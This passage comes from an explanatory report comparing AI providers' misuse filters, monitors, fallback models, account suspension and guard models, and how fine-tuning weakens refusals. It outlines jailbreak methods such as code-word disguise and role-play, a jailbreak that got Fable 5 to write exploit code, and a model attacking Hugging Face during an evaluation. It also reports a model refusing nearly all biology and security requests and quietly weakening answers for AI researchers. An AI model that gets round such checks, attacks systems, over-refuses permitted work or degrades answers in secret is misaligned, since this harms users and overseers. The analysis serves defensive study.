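These figures can't be compared directly with those for ChatGPT Agent, because the test cases differ, but they give some idea of how much the two checks overlap. Suppose the overall figure counts every case that either check caught, and all three figures come from the same cases. If the checks failed independently, the system would catch 98.7% of the biology cases and 94.9% of the cybersecurity cases. The actual biology figure is somewhat lower. The cybersecurity figure is much lower, and less than one percentage point above the figure for the answer check alone. Under these assumptions, the answer check would have caught nearly every cybersecurity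 case that the prompt check caught.

Cybersecurity is probably harder because the same work can be defensive or criminal, depending on who owns the computer. OpenAI allows users to debug code and search it for flaws, but forbids chained attacks on other people's live systems. A single exchange may not show which kind of work the user is doing.

In OpenAI's threat model, serious cyberattacks take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, which gives a filter many chances to catch them. Even a filter with 80.6% recall would almost certainly catch at least one of 20 harmful exchanges if its mistakes were independent. But they may not be independent, because a universal jailbreak can hide all 20 exchanges in the same way.

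While the filters became stricter, the trained model became slightly more permissive about biology. Sol avoided unsafe answers to 94.3% of the most severe test prompts, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5, and to 91.1% of the dual-use prompts, down from 92.6%. In return, it avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of the harmless prompts, up from 91.7%. This division of labour is sensible if the filter is reliable, but it makes a filter failure more serious.

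An outside test of the biology safeguards gave less favourable results. After Sol's limited release, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. The best models refused more than 90%, using a combination of trained refusals and filters. SecureBio and OpenAI may well disagree about which prompts should be refused, which would explain part of the gap between 66% and OpenAI's 94.8%. Measuring a filter against the company's own policy can't show whether that policy is too narrow.

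With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the monitors more of the surrounding conversation history for high-risk users, so that they could catch abuse spread over several conversations. It also added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model itself is exceeding its authority, whatever the user wants. If this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be asked to review the action. If the task is running through the programming interface, it stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

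OpenAI adopted similar internal monitoring after one of its models attacked the software platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Maundrill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that classifiers pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes. That may be fast enough to contain a misbehaving model in a laboratory, but a filter on a chat service has to act within seconds.

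GPT-6.2 followed in November. Its biology filters are still separate from the model's training, since SecureBio could test the model with them switched off. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes threat modelling for AI self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up AI research. The safeguards section for GPT-5.6 had covered only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Threat modelling doesn't necessarily lead to a new filter, but OpenAI used it to decide what its biology filter should block.

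A day after that card, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out its safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. When employees start to use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and watches its behaviour closely. For public release, OpenAI aims to protect against both misuse and misalignment. The original filter for ChatGPT Agent addressed only misuse, so the real-time layer is now meant to address misalignment as well.

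### Google: adjustable thresholds and activation probes

Google's Gemini API, through which developers use its models, has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. According to Google's 2025 documentation, a classifier rates the probability that a text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and the developer chooses the level at which blocking starts. The filters apply to both the prompt and the answer. They were off by default for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.

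These ratings measure how likely a text is to be unsafe, not how bad it would be. A petty insult that almost certainly counts as harassment can get a higher rating than an ambiguous request for something far worse. A developer who blocks only high-probability content will stop the insult but may let the request through. Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, also lets customers take severity into account.

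Developers cannot turn off some blocks, and Google's main example is the block on content that endangers children. The model also keeps its safety training, so it is still restricted when the adjustable filters are off.

The probes that Kramár and colleagues built to detect cyberattack misuse were research prototypes, but Google DeepMind says the findings informed probes it has deployed in public versions of Gemini. The researchers also searched for better probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test programs, and the early results were promising. Automating this search could help because Google releases new models often and each may need a new probe.

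The deployed probes are harder to assess than the prototypes. Google has published error rates for the research versions, but not the live thresholds or the share of traffic that the probes flag. It also has not disclosed whether the live service uses the kind of cascade favoured in the research.

### Microsoft: when to check a streamed answer

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's and other companies' models through its Azure cloud and adds its own content filters. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, the Azure filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each text as safe, low, medium or high in severity. By default they block prompts and answers rated medium or high. A customer can make the filters stricter or block only high severity, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn them off entirely.

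Azure also has filters called Prompt Shields, which look for attempts to manipulate the model rather than for harmful subjects. One checks the user's prompt for jailbreaks and is on by default. Another checks documents that the model reads for planted instructions, but the customer has to turn it on.

Azure customers can choose when the filter checks streamed answers. In the default mode, Azure holds back a short stretch of text, checks it and then releases it, so the answer arrives in bursts but the user sees only text that has passed. In the asynchronous mode, Azure sends the text immediately, before the filter has finished checking it. Microsoft says the warning will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. That is roughly 170 English words, enough for a complete set of short instructions, and the customer's software has to remove what the user has already seen.

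The delay may be acceptable for insults, but it would protect poorly against a dangerous recipe, because withdrawing the text afterwards achieves nothing.

If Azure's filtering is unavailable or too slow, the request still goes through, and the response includes an error message saying that it wasn't filtered. This keeps the customer's product running, but a customer who ignores the message may deliver unfiltered text without knowing it. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI reported that both parts of its system were more than 99.9% reliable. At a million exchanges a day, even a 0.1% failure rate would affect 1,000 of them, so it matters whether a broken filter blocks exchanges or lets them through.

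### xAI: filters on selected topics

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) divides the most serious risks into malicious use and loss of control, and commits the company to evaluating the model's behaviour and adding safeguards. For malicious use, xAI relies partly on filters that look for particular topics in the user's request, chiefly biological and chemical weapons. A narrow filter of this kind is cheap to run and leaves most users alone. But a filter that checks only the request can't notice when an innocent-looking question draws out a dangerous answer. OpenAI and Anthropic check the answer as well for that reason.

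### One request, two designs

Suppose a graduate student asks why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. The student is honest, and the question is plainly worded.

In a topic-first design such as OpenAI's, the small classifier flags the exchange as biology and passes it to the reasoning monitor, which blocks the answer because it contains detailed help with a dangerous kind of experiment. The student gets nothing useful unless the laboratory belongs to OpenAI's access programme for biology research.

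A jailbreak-first design would start by looking for manipulation, such as encoded text, an order to ignore the rules or an elaborate role-play. Azure's Prompt Shields work this way, but none of these providers relies on such a check alone. The student's question has no such features, so it would go straight to the model, whose training would be the only safeguard. In OpenAI's dual-use tests, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an unsafe answer about one time in eleven. Such an answer would suit the student, but someone with worse intentions could ask the same question.

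Suppose that person disguises the question by replacing every biological term with an agreed code word. A jailbreak detector has a fair chance of detecting the odd instructions that set up the code. A topic classifier that reads only the text may fail to detect the biological topic, in which case the exchange never reaches the reasoning monitor, which might have decoded it. Topic classifiers that read activations should be better at detecting the topic, because the model has to identify the real subject to give a useful answer. That is a good reason to run them alongside the older, text-only kind, as OpenAI does for Sol and Terra.

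The novelist from the earlier sections has the opposite problem. Asking a model to play a frightened chemist resembles a role-play jailbreak, so a jailbreak detector may block the request. A topic-first system would detect the chemistry but let the scene through because it contains no usable instructions.

Neither design works well against a project split into harmless-looking questions from several accounts, because no single exchange contains a forbidden answer or a trick.

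The comparison below uses OpenAI's 2026 documents for its monitors and the 2025 documentation for the Google and Microsoft content filters.

| Filter | What it checks | When | Kind of model | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI misuse monitor | Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | On the prompt and during the answer | Topic classifiers, then a reasoning model | Only OpenAI; vetted users get looser limits |
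| OpenAI misalignment monitor | The model's reasoning and actions | While the model works | System of classifiers; details undisclosed | Only OpenAI; some users can review a paused action |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Ordinary harmful content | When the developer calls it | Classifier built on GPT-4o | The developer, by not using it |
| Gemini adjustable filters | Harassment, hate, sexual and dangerous content | On the prompt and the answer | Classifier; details undisclosed | The developer |
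| Gemini fixed blocks | Content that endangers children, and other core harms | On the prompt and the answer | Undisclosed | Only Google |
| Gemini misuse probes | Cyberattacks in the published research; live coverage undisclosed | On the prompt in the research; live timing undisclosed | Probes on activations | Undisclosed, presumably only Google |
| Azure content filters | Hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Before delivery, or shortly after it in asynchronous mode | Classifiers | The customer, with Microsoft's approval |
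| Azure Prompt Shields | Jailbreaks and planted instructions | Before the model answers | Classifiers | The customer |
| xAI topic filters | Chiefly biological and chemical weapons | On the request | Classifier; details undisclosed | Undisclosed, presumably only xAI |

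## What happens after a flag, and what wrong flags cost

A classifier only produces a score, and the provider decides what the service does when the score is too high. The simplest response is to stop the answer. The service can also pass the request to a less capable model, log the exchange for human reviewers, suspend the account, or exempt users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Milder measures include steering the model's answer and warning the user, both listed in *Safeguarding Claude*, a summary of Anthropic's practice on the programming site C# Corner.

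These responses have very different effects on attackers and on honest users whom the classifier has flagged by mistake:

| Response | What an attacker gets | What a wrongly flagged user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the answer | Nothing more, except the knowledge that the filter fired | The answer |
| Use a weaker model | The weaker model's help | The difference in quality |
| Log for review | The full answer | Some privacy |
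| Suspend the account | Nothing, until they open another | All access |
| Exempt vetted users | Full help, if they pass the vetting | Time and privacy, in order to qualify |

A provider can therefore tolerate many more false positives from a classifier that only writes to a log than from one that closes accounts.

### Handing the request to a weaker model

Anthropic relies heavily on weaker models to protect Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. At first, Anthropic gave Mythos only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity, and everyone else got Fable. When Fable's classifiers block a request about cybersecurity or biology, the service notifies the user and an older model answers instead. The fallback was Opus 4.8 at launch, and Opus 5 had replaced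 it for biology by August.

When the classifier wrongly flags a request, the user loses less from a fallback to an older model than from a refusal. If a user would value Fable's answer at 10, the older model's at 8 and a refusal at 0, a mistaken refusal loses 10 and a mistaken fallback loses 2. The provider could make five times as many mistakes for the same total loss, so it can use a much more sensitive filter.

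This works only if it is acceptable for a malicious user to get the weaker model's help. Anthropic says that Opus 5 lacks Fable's ability in biology and can't help such a user as much. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable could give a malicious user capabilities they could not get elsewhere.

Falling back to the older model is less helpful to specialists, who may have chosen Fable because the older model wasn't good enough. Switching can also disrupt long tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and that some users' sessions had stopped partway through a task.

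### How one jailbreak took Fable 5 offline

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

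The company then tested whether weaker models could do what Fable had done. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a newsletter, Anthropic's statement of June 12 called the jailbreak "narrow". By June 30 the company had a more detailed scale, on which "narrow" would have been a harsher verdict than the one it gave:

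- A minor jailbreak unblocks requests that are probably harmless but that the filter blocks as a precaution. It may sometimes reach ambiguous requests too.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains one specific kind of harmful help.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

Anthropic classed all the Fable jailbreaks reported so far as minor. The comparison with weaker models is good evidence of this for the answers in Amazon's report, but it can't show how much someone could have obtained with the same technique. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable is the same model behind a filter. A government that had just learned of a hole in the filter had some reason to worry about what else might get through.

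Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure does not reliably predict how the classifier would handle a new technique. CAISI tried both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

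The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable on June 30. Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to the Center for AI Safety, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks in the models, collaborate on future releases, and notify the government of malicious activity.

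The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic's assessment of the jailbreak is right, programmers are putting up with these extra flags for a fix that mostly blocks help available from weaker models. The fix may still have been worthwhile, since it helped restore access for everyone. A government and a company that agreed on how to measure severity might have settled the matter with less disruption.

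Anthropic is drafting such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
2. how many different offensive tasks it works for;
3. how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
4. how easily someone could find or obtain the technique.

Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion because other models could produce the same results. It might score higher on the others, so its overall score would depend largely on how the scores are combined. Anthropic has asked for criticism of the proposal and opened a programme for security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

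### What security and biology users lost

Anthropic set Fable's filter to block cybersecurity requests that could be either defensive or criminal, along with a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

The margin makes jailbreaks harder. If a filter blocks anything it scores as at least 50% likely to be harmful, a disguise that lowers a dangerous request's score from 90% to 30% will get the request through. With a threshold of 5%, the same disguise will fail. But the lower threshold also blocks every honest request that scores between 5% and 50%. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A security professional who paid for Fable would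 often have been using Opus 4.8 instead.

Biologists had a similar problem at launch with the block on almost all biology. Constantin describes the block as a running joke. Even after the August update, one observer joked that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

Anthropic defends the original block by arguing that harmful and beneficial biology can look very similar. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The company says it knew the block would frustrate legitimate users, but that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

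The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. It mainly helps students, healthcare professionals, and people with everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Dual-use work still triggers the fallback, so Anthropic concedes that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% reduction covers fallbacks of all kinds, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. It does suggest how imprecise the first filter was, because if the new filter is right to let those requests through, at least 85% of the original biology fallbacks were unnecessary.

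### Limits that users could not see

Users at least see a notice when Fable's biology or cybersecurity filters switch them to another model. At launch, Fable also had a restriction affecting AI researchers and developers, with no such notice. Fortune (2026) reported that the model would still answer, but that Anthropic had used "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

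Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. The objection is particularly serious in research. A researcher can respond to a refusal by using another model, but may conclude from a deliberately weakened answer that an idea doesn't work and abandon it. Anthropic later reversed its position on invisible safeguards.

An attacker who sees a block learns which wording to change, which is a real argument for secrecy. A provider can get much of the same advantage by leaving the answer unchanged and reviewing the conversation afterwards. The user then loses some privacy but can still rely on the answer.

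### Why most flags are wrong

At a flag rate of 0.05%, which Anthropic reported for its newest published classifiers, a service that handles 100 million exchanges produces 50,000 flags. If 1,000 of the exchanges are real attempts at serious misuse and the filter catches 95% of them, the share of flags that are correct is

950 / 50,000 = 1.9%.

The other 49,050 flags are mistakes. Catching every attempt would raise the share of correct flags only to 2%, since the filter misses just 50. Halving the mistakes would raise it to 3.7%. For half of all flags to be correct, the filter could make only 950 mistakes, or about one in every 100,000 exchanges.

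The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many people are attempting misuse, which nobody knows. With the same flag rate and 95% catch rate, 0.19% of flags would be correct if there were 100 real attempts, and 19% if there were 10,000. A filter with a low flag rate rarely interrupts people, but most of its flags may still be wrong.

Whether 49,050 mistakes are tolerable depends on what the service does after a flag. If it only stops the answer, about one exchange in 2,000 is wrongly interrupted, which most customers would hardly notice. If people review every flag for five minutes, the work takes more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. If a single flag closes an account, the provider could lose tens of thousands of innocent customers.

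Counting flags by account makes attackers much easier to identify. Suppose the 100 million exchanges come from 500,000 accounts with 200 exchanges each, and 50 of these accounts make 20 harmful attempts each. An innocent account receives about 0.1 wrong flags on average. If wrong flags fall at random, about one innocent account in 7,000, or about 70 in total, will receive three or more flags, as will nearly all of the 50 attackers. About 40% of the accounts with three or more flags then belong to attackers, while only 2% of individual flags are correct.

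Wrong flags fall mostly on people such as virologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work resembles misuse. One of them could easily get three flags in a morning. A rule that counts flags will pick out these people along with the attackers, so somebody still has to find out who each flagged user is and what they are doing.

After Anthropic discovered that 133 million of its contractors' chats had run without its bioweapon filters, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search the human side of the conversations for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use.

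Many of the flags were probably right about the text, since red-teamers write harmful requests as part of their job. Anthropic could set aside about 95% of the transcripts because it knew who had written them, but a provider knows much less about an ordinary customer.

### Reviewing conversations afterwards

A service that reviews conversations after the model has answered can spend more time on them and compare many at once. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude do the first part of this review. After each answer, the service adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

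The user doesn't see this exchange, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation. It takes little extra computation because the model's intermediate results for the conversation are still in memory, so Claude doesn't have to process the text again. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 puts the extra computation at less than 2% in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). In the headline, the outlet accuses Claude of secretly monitoring users around the clock.

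The training has two stages. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, reads the full safety rules and writes example assessments, which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude to imitate. The loss excludes the rest of each conversation so that Claude doesn't also learn to imitate harmful requests or answers. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards assessments that have the right format, correctly identify harm, its category and any refusal, and give a priority close to the stronger model's.

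On Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they leave out harm that both missed and may count some harmless conversations as misses.

A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for a filter that blocks answers. On 100 million conversations, it would produce about a million wrong flags, 20 times as many as all the flags in the earlier example. But self-assessment covers many kinds of harm, including fraud and child abuse, which are presumably much more common than attempts to build weapons. If 1% of conversations were potentially harmful, 780,000 flags would be correct and 990,000 wrong, so about 44% of flags would be correct. The total of about 1.77 million would still be too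 many to read one by one. According to 凤凰网, the system groups each day's flags by organisation every night and sends the accounts with several high-risk flags to the safety team.

Larger models do this much better. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again with 1% false positives. (Fable's 78% presumably comes from a harder test.) Anthropic also removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data and found that Claude still caught almost as many of these cases. This suggests that Claude was using a general understanding of harm, not just memorised categories.

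Anthropic has used the method since June. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one case described by 凤凰网, Anthropic used it to find more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the company used it to find a group automating scams with Claude's coding tool.

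### Can a deceived model judge itself?

*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) raises an objection to having a model assess its own conversations. A jailbreak may work by persuading the model that a harmful request is legitimate, and the model may still be persuaded when it makes the assessment. A separate moderation model understands less of the context, but the attacker hasn't spent the conversation trying to persuade it.

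Anthropic's own results partly support the objection. When the company tested self-assessment as a live filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. The filter stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, a poor result for a method that agrees so well with a stronger classifier on ordinary traffic. 凤凰网 attributes this to feedback, because an attacker who sees a block can keep changing the prompt until it gets through, and this explanation and the objection could both be true.

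However, a jailbreak may make a model more likely to answer a request without making it classify the request as harmless. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, for example, models answered requests they had identified as harmful. Such a model could still report that a request is harmful when asked directly, which may be why self-assessment works as well as it does.

Attackers will presumably learn to write prompts that also mislead the assessment. Because the assessment is silent, they can't easily tell whether they have succeeded until Anthropic acts against the account. That is a good reason to use the assessment for later review, but such review offers little protection against someone who needs only one dangerous answer. O'Shei expects businesses to keep both self-assessment and independent controls that the model can't override, and the evidence so far supports doing so.

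### Suspending accounts

A provider that finds sustained misuse can close the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. The people behind them used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The only case involving Fable or Mythos-class models was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers.

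This is consistent with Fable's stricter filters working, but it is weak evidence. Fable was publicly available for less than three of the nine months, and the report is a selection of notable cases. Some attackers may also have preferred cheaper models, or used Fable without getting caught.

Suspension works best against people who can't easily return under another name. It is also the most damaging response when the provider is wrong. An API account may belong to a company with thousands of users, all of whom would lose the service because of one person's requests. A provider therefore needs much stronger evidence to suspend an account than to stop an answer.

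### What vetted users have to give up

Providers mainly respond to frustrated specialists by offering them a less restricted service once they have proved who they are. Glasswing does this for cybersecurity. For biology, Anthropic introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biological work.

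This approach uses information that no text classifier has, so it can distinguish the graduate student whose virus experiment keeps failing from an attacker who sends the same question. But the protection is only as good as the vetting. Someone who steals a vetted account or gets a job at a vetted laboratory also gets the less restricted model.

That is presumably why the conditions can be demanding. OpenAI, for example, requires some cybersecurity customers to register their network addresses. A large company can assign someone to the paperwork, but an independent security researcher who works from several places may find it much harder to qualify, even if their work is legitimate.

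June's suspension is an argument in favour of identity checks, even from the users' point of view. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept the models available to Americans while the restriction was in force. Everyone lost access partly because the company knew so little about its customers. (Foreign users would have been no better off.)

Data retention is a separate obstacle, because some businesses don't let providers keep the conversations needed for later review. They may have good reasons, such as medical confidentiality or trade secrets. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on one attempt at a compromise. In November, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which checks for misuse across many requests. Customers still have to accept the monitoring, but the conversations stay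 in their own cloud storage instead of being kept by Anthropic.

### Holding back the model

A provider can also delay a model's release if its filter is unsatisfactory. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep pace with development.

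The pause is separate from another delay Amodei announced the same day. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Neither measure is a halt to development, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers infeasible and undesirable. A pause on general release still allows a company to give new models to vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

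In June, Anthropic had made the opposite choice with Fable 5, releasing it with a biology filter that it knew was too broad.

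## Open-weight models and user fine-tuning

Anthropic could launch Fable 5 behind a broad filter and loosen the filter two months later because the model ran only on computers that the company or its partners control. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that option. Every copy starts with the trained refusals, but its owner can leave out the filters and remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

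Some open-weight models refuse few harmful requests even before anyone modifies them. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI found that the model's safeguards let it help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models it was compared with. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI thought the model might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but this matters less because it grants so many requests without a jailbreak.

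### Filters that anyone can add

Several companies publish guard models, which are open-weight classifiers that a deployer can run alongside any language model. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) compared three of the best-known ones on five public sets of prompts, but did not include Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

| Guard model | What it reads | What it returns | Average F1 |
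|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | A prompt or an answer, including images | Safe or unsafe, with the categories violated | 0.691 |
| ShieldGemma 27B (Google) | A prompt or an answer, with a written guideline | The probability that the text breaks the guideline | 0.709 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (OpenAI) | Any text, with the deployer's own policy | Its reasoning and a decision | 0.807 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | A prompt or an answer; one version follows the answer as the model writes it | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category | Not tested |

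F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

The averages don't show how much a guard's scores can vary between datasets. ShieldGemma had the highest score of any system on OpenAI's moderation data, 0.814, but scored only 0.512 on a set with many adversarial prompts. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.441 on prompts from real conversations. A deployer who chose either guard for its best result could find that it performs much worse on other prompts.

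Specialised training also seems to have added little. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model instructed to classify the prompts, averaged 0.749 and beat Llama Guard 4. The ordinary gpt-oss-120B averaged 0.803, almost the same as gpt-oss-safeguard. The main attraction of gpt-oss-safeguard is that a deployer can write the policy, and a test against fixed labels does little to measure that benefit.

Ferrao and colleagues also entered their own classifier, which they had trained to identify what the user wants before judging the prompt. It came first with 0.836, a result they had an interest in. They tested only prompts, so the figures don't measure how well the guards judge answers. The labels are also uncertain, since their annotators agreed with the original labels only 72% of the time when they relabelled difficult prompts from an existing dataset.

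None of the five sets focuses on weapons, so these scores can't be compared with the results for Anthropic's or OpenAI's strictest filters. They suggest that a deployer can get a reasonable general-purpose filter for free, but someone running an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop is unlikely to run a 120-billion-parameter guard model as well.

### Downloaded and hosted copies

Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, argued that nobody can place safety measures between an open-weight model and its user. The developer cannot do so once the weights are public, but a company that hosts the model can add its own checks. Many people use hosted models, partly because the largest open models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

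When a company hosts an open-weight model, its filters protect only its own service. A customer who finds them annoying can move to another host with the same model, or rent computers and run it without filters. A customer who leaves a closed model's provider has to switch to a different model.

Testers therefore need to report which copy they used. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of two open models in 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the task a few times got past the refusal. UK AISI did not run the models through their developers' own services, so the finding applies to the weights, and DeepSeek's own service might have blocked more.

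### How little training it takes to weaken refusals

The best-known early evidence that fine-tuning can undo safety training comes from a closed model. In 2023 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo by uploading examples, while the weights stayed on its own computers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made the model follow nearly any harmful instruction. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 chat model was just as easy to change. Both companies had used thousands or millions of examples in their safety training.

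A second set of ten examples contained nothing explicitly harmful but had much the same effect. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the models on ordinary public datasets meant to make them more useful reduced their safety, though to a smaller extent.

Later work on open models reaches similar conclusions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reviews earlier studies and concludes that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing techniques for making a model resist tampering. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of examples.) It also quotes earlier research that describes the usual effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact, so an attacker may have to remove only the wrapper.

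Most people who fine-tune a model want it to write better code or speak better Russian, and aren't trying to change its refusals. But their changes may accidentally make it less safe, which matters to any company that takes a ready-made model from a public site. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited such models on 15 public benchmarks. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on four measures, where higher is better, and compared it with the original model. Their main group was eight models related to Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They also tested a patch, described below.

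| | Safety | Cyber misuse | Answering harmless prompts | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the original model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Average change in the eight models | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 | −4.2 |
| Average change from adding the patch | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

The largest part of the headline 4.2-point gap reflects general ability rather than safety. Safety alone fell by 4.9 points.

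Two models account for much of even that figure. One of the eight is the Llama model from before Meta trained it to follow instructions, not a fine-tuned version of the original, so it scored far worse on safety. Without it, the average gap is about 2.6 points, the loss of safety is about 3.1, and the loss on cyber misuse is only 0.6. Another model lost 14 points of safety, while a Russian-language one gained 6.

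The original model was also not very safe to begin with. Its score of 55.8 means that it gave harmful answers in roughly 44% of the safety tests. This probably explains why a version whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points lower.

In a second group, four models derived from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, safety rose slightly on average, but scores on harmless prompts fell by 20 points because the models refused needlessly. Fine-tuning makes a model's safety behaviour less predictable, and an organisation can't assume which direction the change will take. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages aren't estimates of how much safety a typical fine-tuned model loses.

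### A patch for fine-tuned models

Han and Takahashi's patch is a small change to a model's weights that requires no training. They find the internal pattern that separates harmful from harmless requests in the original model, then strengthen that pattern in models derived from the original. They prepare one patch for each family of models, and a deployer can add or remove it when loading the model.

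On the Llama group the patch recovered 2.3 of the 4.2 points, or about 55%. It more than made up for the loss of safety, but the models refused slightly more harmless prompts than before. Its benefits shrank or disappeared elsewhere:

- On the small Qwen models it recovered 36% of the gap.
- On four models derived from Llama-3.1-8B it recovered 10%.
- On four derived from Qwen3.5-27B it made the average slightly worse. Safety rose by 5.6 points, but the score for answering harmless prompts fell by 7.6.

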